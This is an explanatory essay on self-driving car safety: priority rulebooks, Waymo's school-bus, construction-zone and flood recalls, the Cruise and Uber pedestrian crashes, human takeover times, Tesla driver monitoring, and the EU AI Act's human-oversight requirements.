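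Chang and colleagues wrote formulas for 19 driving rules and found that small differences in a formula can change which path is best. Their standard score for clearance is the worst single shortfall, and an alternative adds up all the shortfalls. Suppose one path comes 0.5 metres too close to another vehicle once, while a second path comes 0.2 metres too close at four moments. The second path is better on the standard score (0.2 against 0.5) but worse on the alternative (0.8 against 0.5).

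### Ranking outcomes that have not happened yet

Censi and colleagues' rulebook compares complete outcomes, but a car has to choose its path before it knows what other road users will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026) adapts the method to predictions in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*. The software estimates how other road users might respond to each path the car could take. For instance, a pedestrian is more likely to step out if the car slows down near a crossing. Each path then has a range of possible scores under each rule, and the designer chooses how to reduce that range to a single risk value ρ, such as the average or the worst case.

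A strict ranking has an awkward consequence here. If one path has a collision risk of 1.0 in ten million and another has 1.1 in ten million but saves two minutes, the planner must take the slower path, because no amount of time can outweigh any increase in collision risk. Lower-ranked rules would hardly ever influence the car. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule a threshold γ and counts only the risk above it:

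r_risk = max(ρ − γ, 0)

With a threshold of 2 in ten million, both paths score zero on collisions, so the planner can choose the faster one. Someone has to set the threshold, which amounts to deciding how much danger is acceptable on an ordinary trip.

Even with a sensible ranking, the software can choose the wrong path if it wrongly predicts what a bus or a pedestrian will do.

### Why a new rule can upset the old ones

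Censi and colleagues call adding a rule a "potentially destructive operation". They prove that a new rule preserves all existing preferences between outcomes if it is added at the very bottom of the ranking. A rule added anywhere higher may reverse some of those preferences.

Suppose a car's rules, in order of priority, are to avoid collisions, to avoid blocking buses and emergency vehicles, and to make progress. An engineer adds a rule to wait for school buses with flashing lights. If the new rule ranks last, the car would drive past the bus to make progress. If it ranks third, the car waits only until the software calculates that the car is blocking the bus. If it ranks second, the car keeps waiting for the bus but may also block an ambulance. The engineer has to check the new rule against each of the old ones.

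The number of these checks can grow faster than the number of rules. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area, which makes 105 pairs. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules, or 19,900 pairs. They proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which leaves only 66 pairs of groups to order. Many pairs of rules can never conflict. But engineers still have to settle conflicts within each group, and they can't assume that a rule that passed its own tests will work alongside the others.

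A fixed list of priorities is easy to apply, but the right order sometimes depends on the circumstances. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on conflicts between two and five traffic rules, uses a fixed list that puts pedestrians' lives first, followed by emergency vehicles, officers directing traffic, traffic lights, signs and road markings. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a method by Manas and Paschke that attaches exceptions to a basic rule. For example, a car may not cross a solid line, except to pass a stalled vehicle with caution. To apply this exception, the software has to determine whether the vehicle has stalled or is waiting at a light, and engineers have to define "caution".

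### The school bus recall

Three Waymo recalls show how priorities and recognition fail in a large robotaxi fleet. In the United States, manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and a fault in driving software counts as a defect even when the company can fix it remotely. Waymo describes the first fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

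Waymo's software had a feature that kept its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. In the autumn of 2025, cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. They did so because the software had calculated that they might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle and should move.

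Earlier versions of the software included the feature without causing this behaviour. The trouble began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. During some encounters with school buses, the updated software wrongly concluded that the car was impeding a priority vehicle. This error brought two sensible duties into conflict, and the car followed the duty to keep out of the way.

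NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* (2025) describes a case from Atlanta. On 22 September, a Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

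Waymo identified the fault in October and updated its cars' software between 5 and 17 November so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Engineers could have prevented these incidents by correcting the prediction, so that the feature didn't activate, or by correcting the ranking, so that a wrong prediction did no harm. Correcting the ranking is safer because it still works after the next change to the prediction method. However, a car that waits whenever it detects flashing lights will sometimes hold up a bus that is trying to leave.

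Waymo has described its prediction software as learned, but it isn't clear from the filings on the three recalls which of the faulty parts engineers wrote by hand and which were trained. The recalls are therefore evidence that priorities are hard to get right in any form, but they don't show whether written rules or trained behaviour handles them better. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, writes that he would expect a system trained end to end to struggle with a rare situation that has special rules. He adds that this may not have been the cause.

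### The federal query into the fix

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the update. In one case in Austin in January 2026, a remote agent had responded incorrectly to the car's prompt about the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

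On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into whether the fix had been adequate and what had caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the update complete (Reuters, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta six more.

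Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query was still open in mid-November and could lead to a demand for another recall, but opening it is not a finding that the fix failed.

NHTSA's statement is compatible with a partly successful fix. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update, and about 50 more passed before the query. If there had been 10 incidents in the first period and 20 in the second, two thirds would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate would have fallen by 64%. The real numbers are unavailable because, as Bot Mutiny notes, NHTSA has kept its total confidential. A useful rate would also require the number of encounters with stopped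 school buses, which NHTSA requested from Waymo in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because a car is cited only if someone catches the violation. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its school buses have enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders. The period since March also includes the summer holidays. Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars broke school bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers did, but he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and he made the estimate before the improvements Waymo describes.

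### Construction zones and flood water

The second recall concerns Waymo cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo says the software may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed lane where construction was under way. Changing how the software ranks its priorities could not have helped in Phoenix, because a rule about construction zones has no effect until the software recognises one. For the Bay Area cars, Waymo cites both a failure to recognise the closure and the priority given to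 avoiding something else, without separating the two. Engineers can fix the second problem by changing the car's priorities, but that won't help a car that doesn't recognise the cones as a closure.

Waymo's remedy for its 3,871 affected cars included improving their recognition of construction zones, giving those zones higher priority relative to other freeway hazards, and making the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. Slowing down limits the damage even if the software later fails to identify the cones, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 100.

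The third recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove on, as Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The incident happened in San Antonio, according to TTNews. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

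The filing does not explain why the car failed to stop, but the requirement to avoid floodwater may have conflicted with the requirement not to stop in traffic. Most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stops on a 40-mile-an-hour road may be hit from behind at full speed. If it slows to 20 instead, the difference in speed is halved and the energy of such a collision falls to a quarter. Slowing is therefore a reasonable response to a puddle. In deep water, however, even a slow car can lose control, so slowing is not enough.

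### Operating limits as a quick repair

Waymo tightened its cars' operating limits on the day of the flood incident. It used weather-related controls and map changes to stop them from driving at times and in places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. In May 2026, NHTSA listed the final remedy as still under development.

An operating limit can take effect long before engineers understand the fault, without retraining or reprogramming the driving software. A mine's control room does much the same when it suspends haulage in heavy rain. However, the limit is crude because it takes cars off roads that turn out to be dry and fails when a street floods unexpectedly.

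Waymo took the same approach with construction zones. It restricted freeway driving on 19 May, started installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. For more than five weeks, the restriction protected the cars from a fault that Waymo had not fully fixed.

| Recall | Stated fault | Operating limit before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 25E084, school buses | Keeping out of the way took priority over waiting | None mentioned in the filing |
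| 26E035, construction zones | Wrong priority, failure to recognise the zone, or both | Freeway driving restricted |
| 26E026, flood water | Car slowed but did not stop | Flood-prone roads excluded in risky weather |

Waymo could have used an operating limit to avoid school buses too, since districts know when the buses run. Austin's school district asked the company to stop operating while students were being picked up and dropped off. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo had complied or planned to. According to Koopman, Waymo refused the district's request. He suggests the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus tracking to avoid the buses.

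If pick-up and drop-off took three hours each school day, the limit would have covered 15 of the 168 hours in a week, or about 9%. The commercial cost would be higher because those hours overlap with the busiest commuting times. A better argument against standing down, from a reader of Koopman's article, is that worse performance in a few rare situations may be worth accepting if driverless cars cause far fewer deaths and injuries overall. This argument is weaker against a limit on certain hours or streets than against a total ban, because the limit would preserve most of the benefit while engineers worked on the fault.

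### The logic of the automatic stop

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) explains that the minimal risk condition is based on the idea that a car that moves less has fewer dangerous interactions with its surroundings. A stationary car can't run into a pedestrian, and stopping gives a remote adviser time to understand the scene. If a sensor fails or heavy rain blinds the cameras, a prompt stop is usually the best response.

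The safety of an automatic stop depends on whether other people can cope with a stationary car. Drivers can go round it on a quiet street, but on a motorway or outside a fire station it becomes a hazard or an obstruction. Developers can reduce the problem by having the car pull over before it stops, but the car would then be driving with software or sensors that may already have failed, and it might hit someone.

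Under the standard, a stop in a "minimal risk condition" is meant to reduce the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk need not be the smallest possible. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this is much weaker than the term suggests.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from reports that Cruise had commissioned.

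| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crossing while the robotaxi is accelerating at about 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi has reached about 22 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan, in the next lane, hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
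| +1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop with her underneath |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over and drags her |
| +5.8 | Wheel slip causes the software to begin another stop |
| +8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The robotaxi could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, according to the technical report by the engineering firm Exponent. It had also accelerated while she was crossing in front of it, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crossing to take due care and reduce speed. As in the school bus recall, the software relied on a prediction when a simple rule to slow down or wait would have been safer.

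The robotaxi made its worst decision after it first stopped. Its software had lost track of the pedestrian and misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a side impact, and the robotaxi began to do so a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Exponent found that an error about the car's location also contributed, as reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

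Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that after any detected collision, a car should wait briefly for remote assistance and should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath. He suspects Cruise had its cars pull over so quickly partly because the public had criticized earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic.

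Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed how they responded to collisions. It told regulators that with the update the car "would have remained stationary" (NHTSA, *PE23018 Close Resume*, 2025). The fix is simple because a car that stays still does not need to locate the pedestrian. It probably makes the cars block traffic more often after minor bumps, but that is a much smaller harm than dragging someone. Few people found out how well the update worked, since California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 and the company later ceased operations.

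Tandon and colleagues mention a driverless vehicle that ran over a pedestrian and pinned them under a tyre, and they blame its sudden stop for making the harm worse. If they mean the Cruise crash, their account conflicts with Koopman's timeline, in which the additional injuries came from the car moving again after it stopped. A second automatic stop limited the harm. When the pedestrian's body caused a wheel to slip, the software entered a degraded mode and stopped the car, although it still had not recognised that anyone was there. Without that stop, the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

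### Blocked ambulances and streets

Driverless cars can do harm even when they stop as designed. Tandon and colleagues collected public accounts of such cases. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. The car obstructed an ambulance crew until first responders steered it out of the way. San Francisco's transport agency reported that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops in traffic lanes, blocking buses and trams.

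Several cars can also stop at once. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood, where they filled narrow streets and could not move. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Cars with the same software may all stop when they encounter the same problem, such as a lost network connection or the San Francisco blackout, whereas human drivers rarely all stop driving at the same moment. Safety assessors will miss this risk if they consider only one stopped car at a time.

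Tandon and colleagues attribute many of these cases to the cars' inability to understand human authority. A police officer can overrule a traffic light with a gesture, and a human driver who sees a firefighter waving will usually reverse out of the way. If a driverless car cannot interpret the gesture, it stops, even though the firefighter may want it to move. Tandon and colleagues recommend that developers teach cars to recognise officials and follow their gestures and spoken instructions, and give remote staff better ways to guide a stopped car.

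This would help, but it also brings back the problem of ranking. In the school bus incidents and the Cruise crash, the software put clearing the road above staying still. But a car blocking an ambulance should clear the road, so neither duty can always come first. Engineers could write an exception that lets a stopped car move for an ambulance unless a person might be under or directly in front of the car. The exception would work only if the car could check the space beneath it, and Cruise's sensors had a poor view of that area at the moment of impact.

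Tandon and colleagues criticize automatic stops but accept that stopping effectively reduces the immediate risk of a crash. Their cases come from news reports, hearings and public records, which cover the stops that caused trouble. Journalists have little to report when a car stops because its sensors have failed and so avoids hitting a cyclist. The cases therefore prove that harmful stops happen, and in more than one city, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

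Without the automatic stop, a car would also have to keep driving when its software cannot work out what is happening. In the flood recall, the danger arose because the car slowed but kept driving. Developers would do better to choose stopping places that leave ramps and fire station exits clear, and to make it quick for a firefighter to move the car by hand. To judge how much protection the stops provide, regulators would need companies to report every automatic stop, including how long the car blocked the road and whether it would otherwise have hit something.

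## People who watch the machine and must take over

If a car's software fails, the car does not have to stop by itself as long as someone in the driver's seat can take over in time. Level 2 features and many automated vehicles under test need that person to supervise constantly, while Level 3 features need them only when the car signals them to take over. This safeguard relies on a driver who is already in the car, but who may have to go from idleness to full control within seconds, after months in which nothing went wrong.

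### What a takeover costs in time

The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand the scene, decide whether to brake or steer, and then get hands and feet to the controls and use them. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments in which 4,556 people went through these steps, nearly all in driving simulators. Participants had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals until the car alerted them or a hazard appeared, such as a stationary vehicle in their lane. The researchers measured how long people took to brake, steer or press a button.

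Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over. A car at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) covers 82 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs another 56 metres to stop, so the hazard has to be at least 138 metres away when the takeover begins.

Some of the experiments compared two conditions directly. The table pairs four of these comparisons with the step that each condition most plausibly delays.

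| Step | Condition | Added time | Added distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The alert is only visible, not audible | 1.41 s | 42 m |
| Understand | The driver's eyes were closed beforehand | 1.19 s | 36 m |
| Decide | There is other traffic around | 0.49 s | 15 m |
| Act | The driver is holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s | 40 m |

The first three rows come from five or fewer studies each, and the delays may overlap, so they can't simply be added together. People were one second faster the second time they faced a takeover. Such practice helps trained test drivers, but not a car owner whose first real emergency comes after years of uneventful driving.

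People also take over more slowly when the situation is less urgent. The average was 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most 8 seconds away and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took almost 20 seconds. The overall average therefore partly reflects how much time the experimenters allowed.

Earlier reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds of warning, and that 10 seconds is adequate. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in 10 seconds. The longest-range radar on a well-documented Uber test car from 2018 reached 180 metres, or 6 seconds ahead at that speed. A car can easily give 10 seconds' notice of the end of a mapped motorway section, but it often cannot give that much notice of a pallet lying in the lane.

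Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers can be much slower than the average and that collisions come from these outliers. They add that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. A driver who took the wheel after two seconds and swerved into the next lane would be recorded as having taken over quickly.

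### Why supervisors stop watching

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem of supervising automation in industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, including emergencies, to the operator. The operator also has to check that the automatic system is working, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than a person.

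Citing research by Norman Mackworth, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching something on which very little happens. In Mackworth's best-known experiment, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a clock face in small steps and reported the rare jumps of twice the usual length. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. They still caught most of the jumps, which is a milder result than Bainbridge's wording suggests but a poor one for a task in which one miss can kill somebody.

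Besides getting bored, supervisors learn to trust the machine. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers flew a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for them. They missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they were very good at catching failures. Over-trust therefore seems to depend heavily on having something else to do, which a driver with a phone always has.

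A more reliable machine can make this worse. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 kilometres and the supervisor catches 99% of them, so one gets through every 100,000 kilometres. If the software improves to one mistake every 10,000 kilometres, but the supervisor pays less attention as a result and catches only 90%, one still gets through every 100,000 kilometres and the system is no safer. If the supervisor catches only 80%, twice as many mistakes get through as before the improvement.

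These invented numbers illustrate that the danger is greatest when software works well enough for its supervisor to trust it, but not well enough to justify that trust. A supervisor stays alert when the system errs often, and a system that errs once in ten million kilometres hardly needs a supervisor.

Skill also fades without practice. Bainbridge noted that an expert who has only watched a process for a long time becomes inexperienced again, and that inexperienced operators overshoot and have to correct themselves, while experienced ones make changes smoothly. Operators also need a sense of what the process is doing. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, whereas a driver who looks up from a phone has about two seconds.

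The obvious ways to keep operators alert have weaknesses. Bainbridge thinks that inserting artificial faults would teach operators to distrust the system. Making them write down readings at intervals does not ensure attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system, and one employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and footage from an inward-facing camera.

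| Seconds before impact | Software | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then riding along the next lane | Looking down |
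| 1.5 | Places an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit her at 63 kilometres an hour. The supervisor braked 0.7 seconds later.

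The radar had detected the woman about twice the average takeover time before the impact, but the software failed to interpret the sensor data correctly. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Uber's engineers also had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing, although the company trained its supervisors to watch for them.

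When the software finally predicted a collision, Uber's design prevented it from braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because the system's false alarms could have caused violent braking. The supervisor had to act during that second, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the design allowed hard braking only if it would avoid the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the car just began to slow.

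If the brakes had reached the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software predicted the collision, the car would have hit her at about 28 kilometres an hour. But Uber had also capped how quickly braking could build up, so even if the car had started braking at that moment, it would have hit her at about 56 kilometres an hour.

The Volvo had a factory-fitted system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians. Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. Its system sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. It avoided her in 17 versions and reduced the impact speed to under 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed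 perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but track tests by the British firm Thatcham Research supported its findings. Uber had in effect removed an independent runtime filter and relied on a person instead.

That person was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive supervisor would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to react. The average of 2.25 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' urgent scenarios is close to the bottom of that range, so an attentive supervisor would probably have prevented the crash.

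Uber had made inattention more likely. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. It seldom checked the recordings from the cameras facing its supervisors. Even so, it caught 18 supervisors breaking its rule on phone use in the 11 months to February 2018. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the supervisor had completed it 73 times in automated mode.

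When Uber resumed testing that December, it put a second person back in the car and kept Volvo's automatic braking on. It also removed the one-second delay, limited speeds to 25 miles an hour, and installed a camera system that alerted the supervisor and a manager if the supervisor looked away for several seconds.

### Tesla Autopilot and the limits of driver monitoring

Tesla asks ordinary car owners to do the supervising that Uber assigned to a trained employee. Its Autopilot feature steers within the lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and the driver must supervise it constantly.

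NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed an investigation, covers 956 reported crashes. NHTSA set aside about half of them because it lacked data, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot played no part. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. Another 145 cars left the road in slippery conditions, and 111 left it after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

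The details suggest that slow reactions were not the main problem. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was visible for over 10. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

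These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, much as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without reading it. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks with a system that drivers could use very freely. When a driver steered a little by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. Other manufacturers' systems paused and then resumed automatically. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

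The investigation shows how supervision fails but not how often, because drivers who took over in time do not appear in crash reports. Tesla's automatic reporting also mostly covers crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to update their software. According to the recall text quoted by Teslarati, the update added checks on the driver and would eventually suspend drivers from using automatic steering if they were repeatedly inattentive. Four months later, NHTSA began to investigate whether the update was enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The crash count alone doesn't show whether the rate rose or fell, but letting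 inattentive drivers switch off part of a safeguard clearly weakens it.

The problem has not gone away. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a member of Congress asked for federal action that September on the misuse of Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving system.

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a better check than a sensor that detects a hand on the wheel. It could have interrupted the Uber supervisor's 26.5-second glance. But if the alert sounds after 3 seconds, a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 90 metres before the driver starts to take over. The camera also cannot detect whether a driver who is facing the road is paying attention. Monitoring can shorten lapses, but there is little public evidence of how many crashes it has prevented.

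### Safety drivers in robotaxis

Robotaxi companies use supervisors mainly while they test. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, still employ test drivers, and the work can be dangerous. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, according to workplace safety records obtained by the news site TechCrunch. One Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. In another, the steering wheel spun and caught the driver's hand. Test drivers can take over faster if they keep their hands close to the wheel, but the software can then turn it against their hands without warning.

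Some robotaxis are no longer designed for someone inside to watch the road and take over. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. They have no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator, so a passenger who sees a danger cannot take over in the usual way. The software has to handle every emergency that develops within seconds, because remote staff would rarely understand the scene in time.

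### Where an attending supervisor works

Bainbridge accepted human supervision where the process leaves people enough time to respond. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should happen automatically. Operators can shut a process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. A process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. By this test, a driver should not be the only protection against a sudden obstacle on a motorway.

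The same person can be an effective safeguard for a slower machine. A robot arm may move at up to 250 millimetres a second while a technician is teaching it, so in 2.72 seconds it travels at most 68 centimetres, compared with 82 metres for the car. The technician's attention is also less critical, because the arm stops when the technician lets go of the enabling switch, whereas a car on Autopilot keeps going when its driver does nothing.

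Clear alarms help operators with the first step, noticing the problem. Bainbridge thought that operators need alarms whenever they must react quickly to a rare event, and that automatic systems should fail obviously. A controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, if a tyre slowly loses air, automatic steering may correct the pull to one side until it no longer can, then hand over a car that is already hard to control. A driver who had been steering would have felt the pull much earlier.

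Supervision works best when the machine can pause safely. If a warehouse robot stops in front of a fallen box, a worker can take a minute to understand the problem, and the only loss is time. The worker still needs to know the machine well enough to restart it safely, as the near miss with the two mining trucks showed. Bainbridge recommended that operators take hands-on control for part of every shift or, failing that, train on a simulator. Operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they get the least experience of emergencies in their normal work.

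### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its outputs, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and intervene, override it or disregard it where necessary. Article 14 also calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system safely. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

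These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The amendments of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 will affect most robots and cars only indirectly. Equivalent requirements for machinery will come through the Machinery Regulation. Road vehicles have their own approval rules, and the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those rules.

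Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks contain little about whether people can realistically meet their requirements. They write about software agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own, but draw on Bainbridge and on the same research as the NTSB. Users of these agents approve so many requests that they stop reading them. The paper recommends adding deliberate pauses, rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skills. The proposals are sensible, but a pause that helps someone review a computer program would not help in a car two seconds from a collision.

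An inspector can test whether a stop button works much more easily than whether a person will stay attentive into the third hour of an uneventful shift. A warning in the manual about over-reliance won't ensure that they do.

### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that supervisors can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, a human operator with little real control similarly takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

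The Tempe crash fits this argument in part. The NTSB named the supervisor's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the supervisor later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly responsible, because she was watching a show against company rules and an attentive person would probably have saved the victim's life. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person's attention, disable the backup and seldom check the cameras.

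In a more recent and less clear case, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas at high speed in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reports that the car was using an automated driving feature. *Tödlicher Tesla-Unfall in Houston* (Felber, 2026) describes conflicting accounts of the system's role and reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, denies it played one. The driver faces a manslaughter charge, according to Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). Whether the charge shifts blame from the machine to the driver depends on what the car was doing, which is disputed.

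A manufacturer can still be responsible when the driver is at fault. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* quotes NHTSA's statement that misuse by a driver "does not necessarily preclude a system defect". The Autopilot recall followed that principle, since Tesla had to change the cars even though their drivers had been inattentive.

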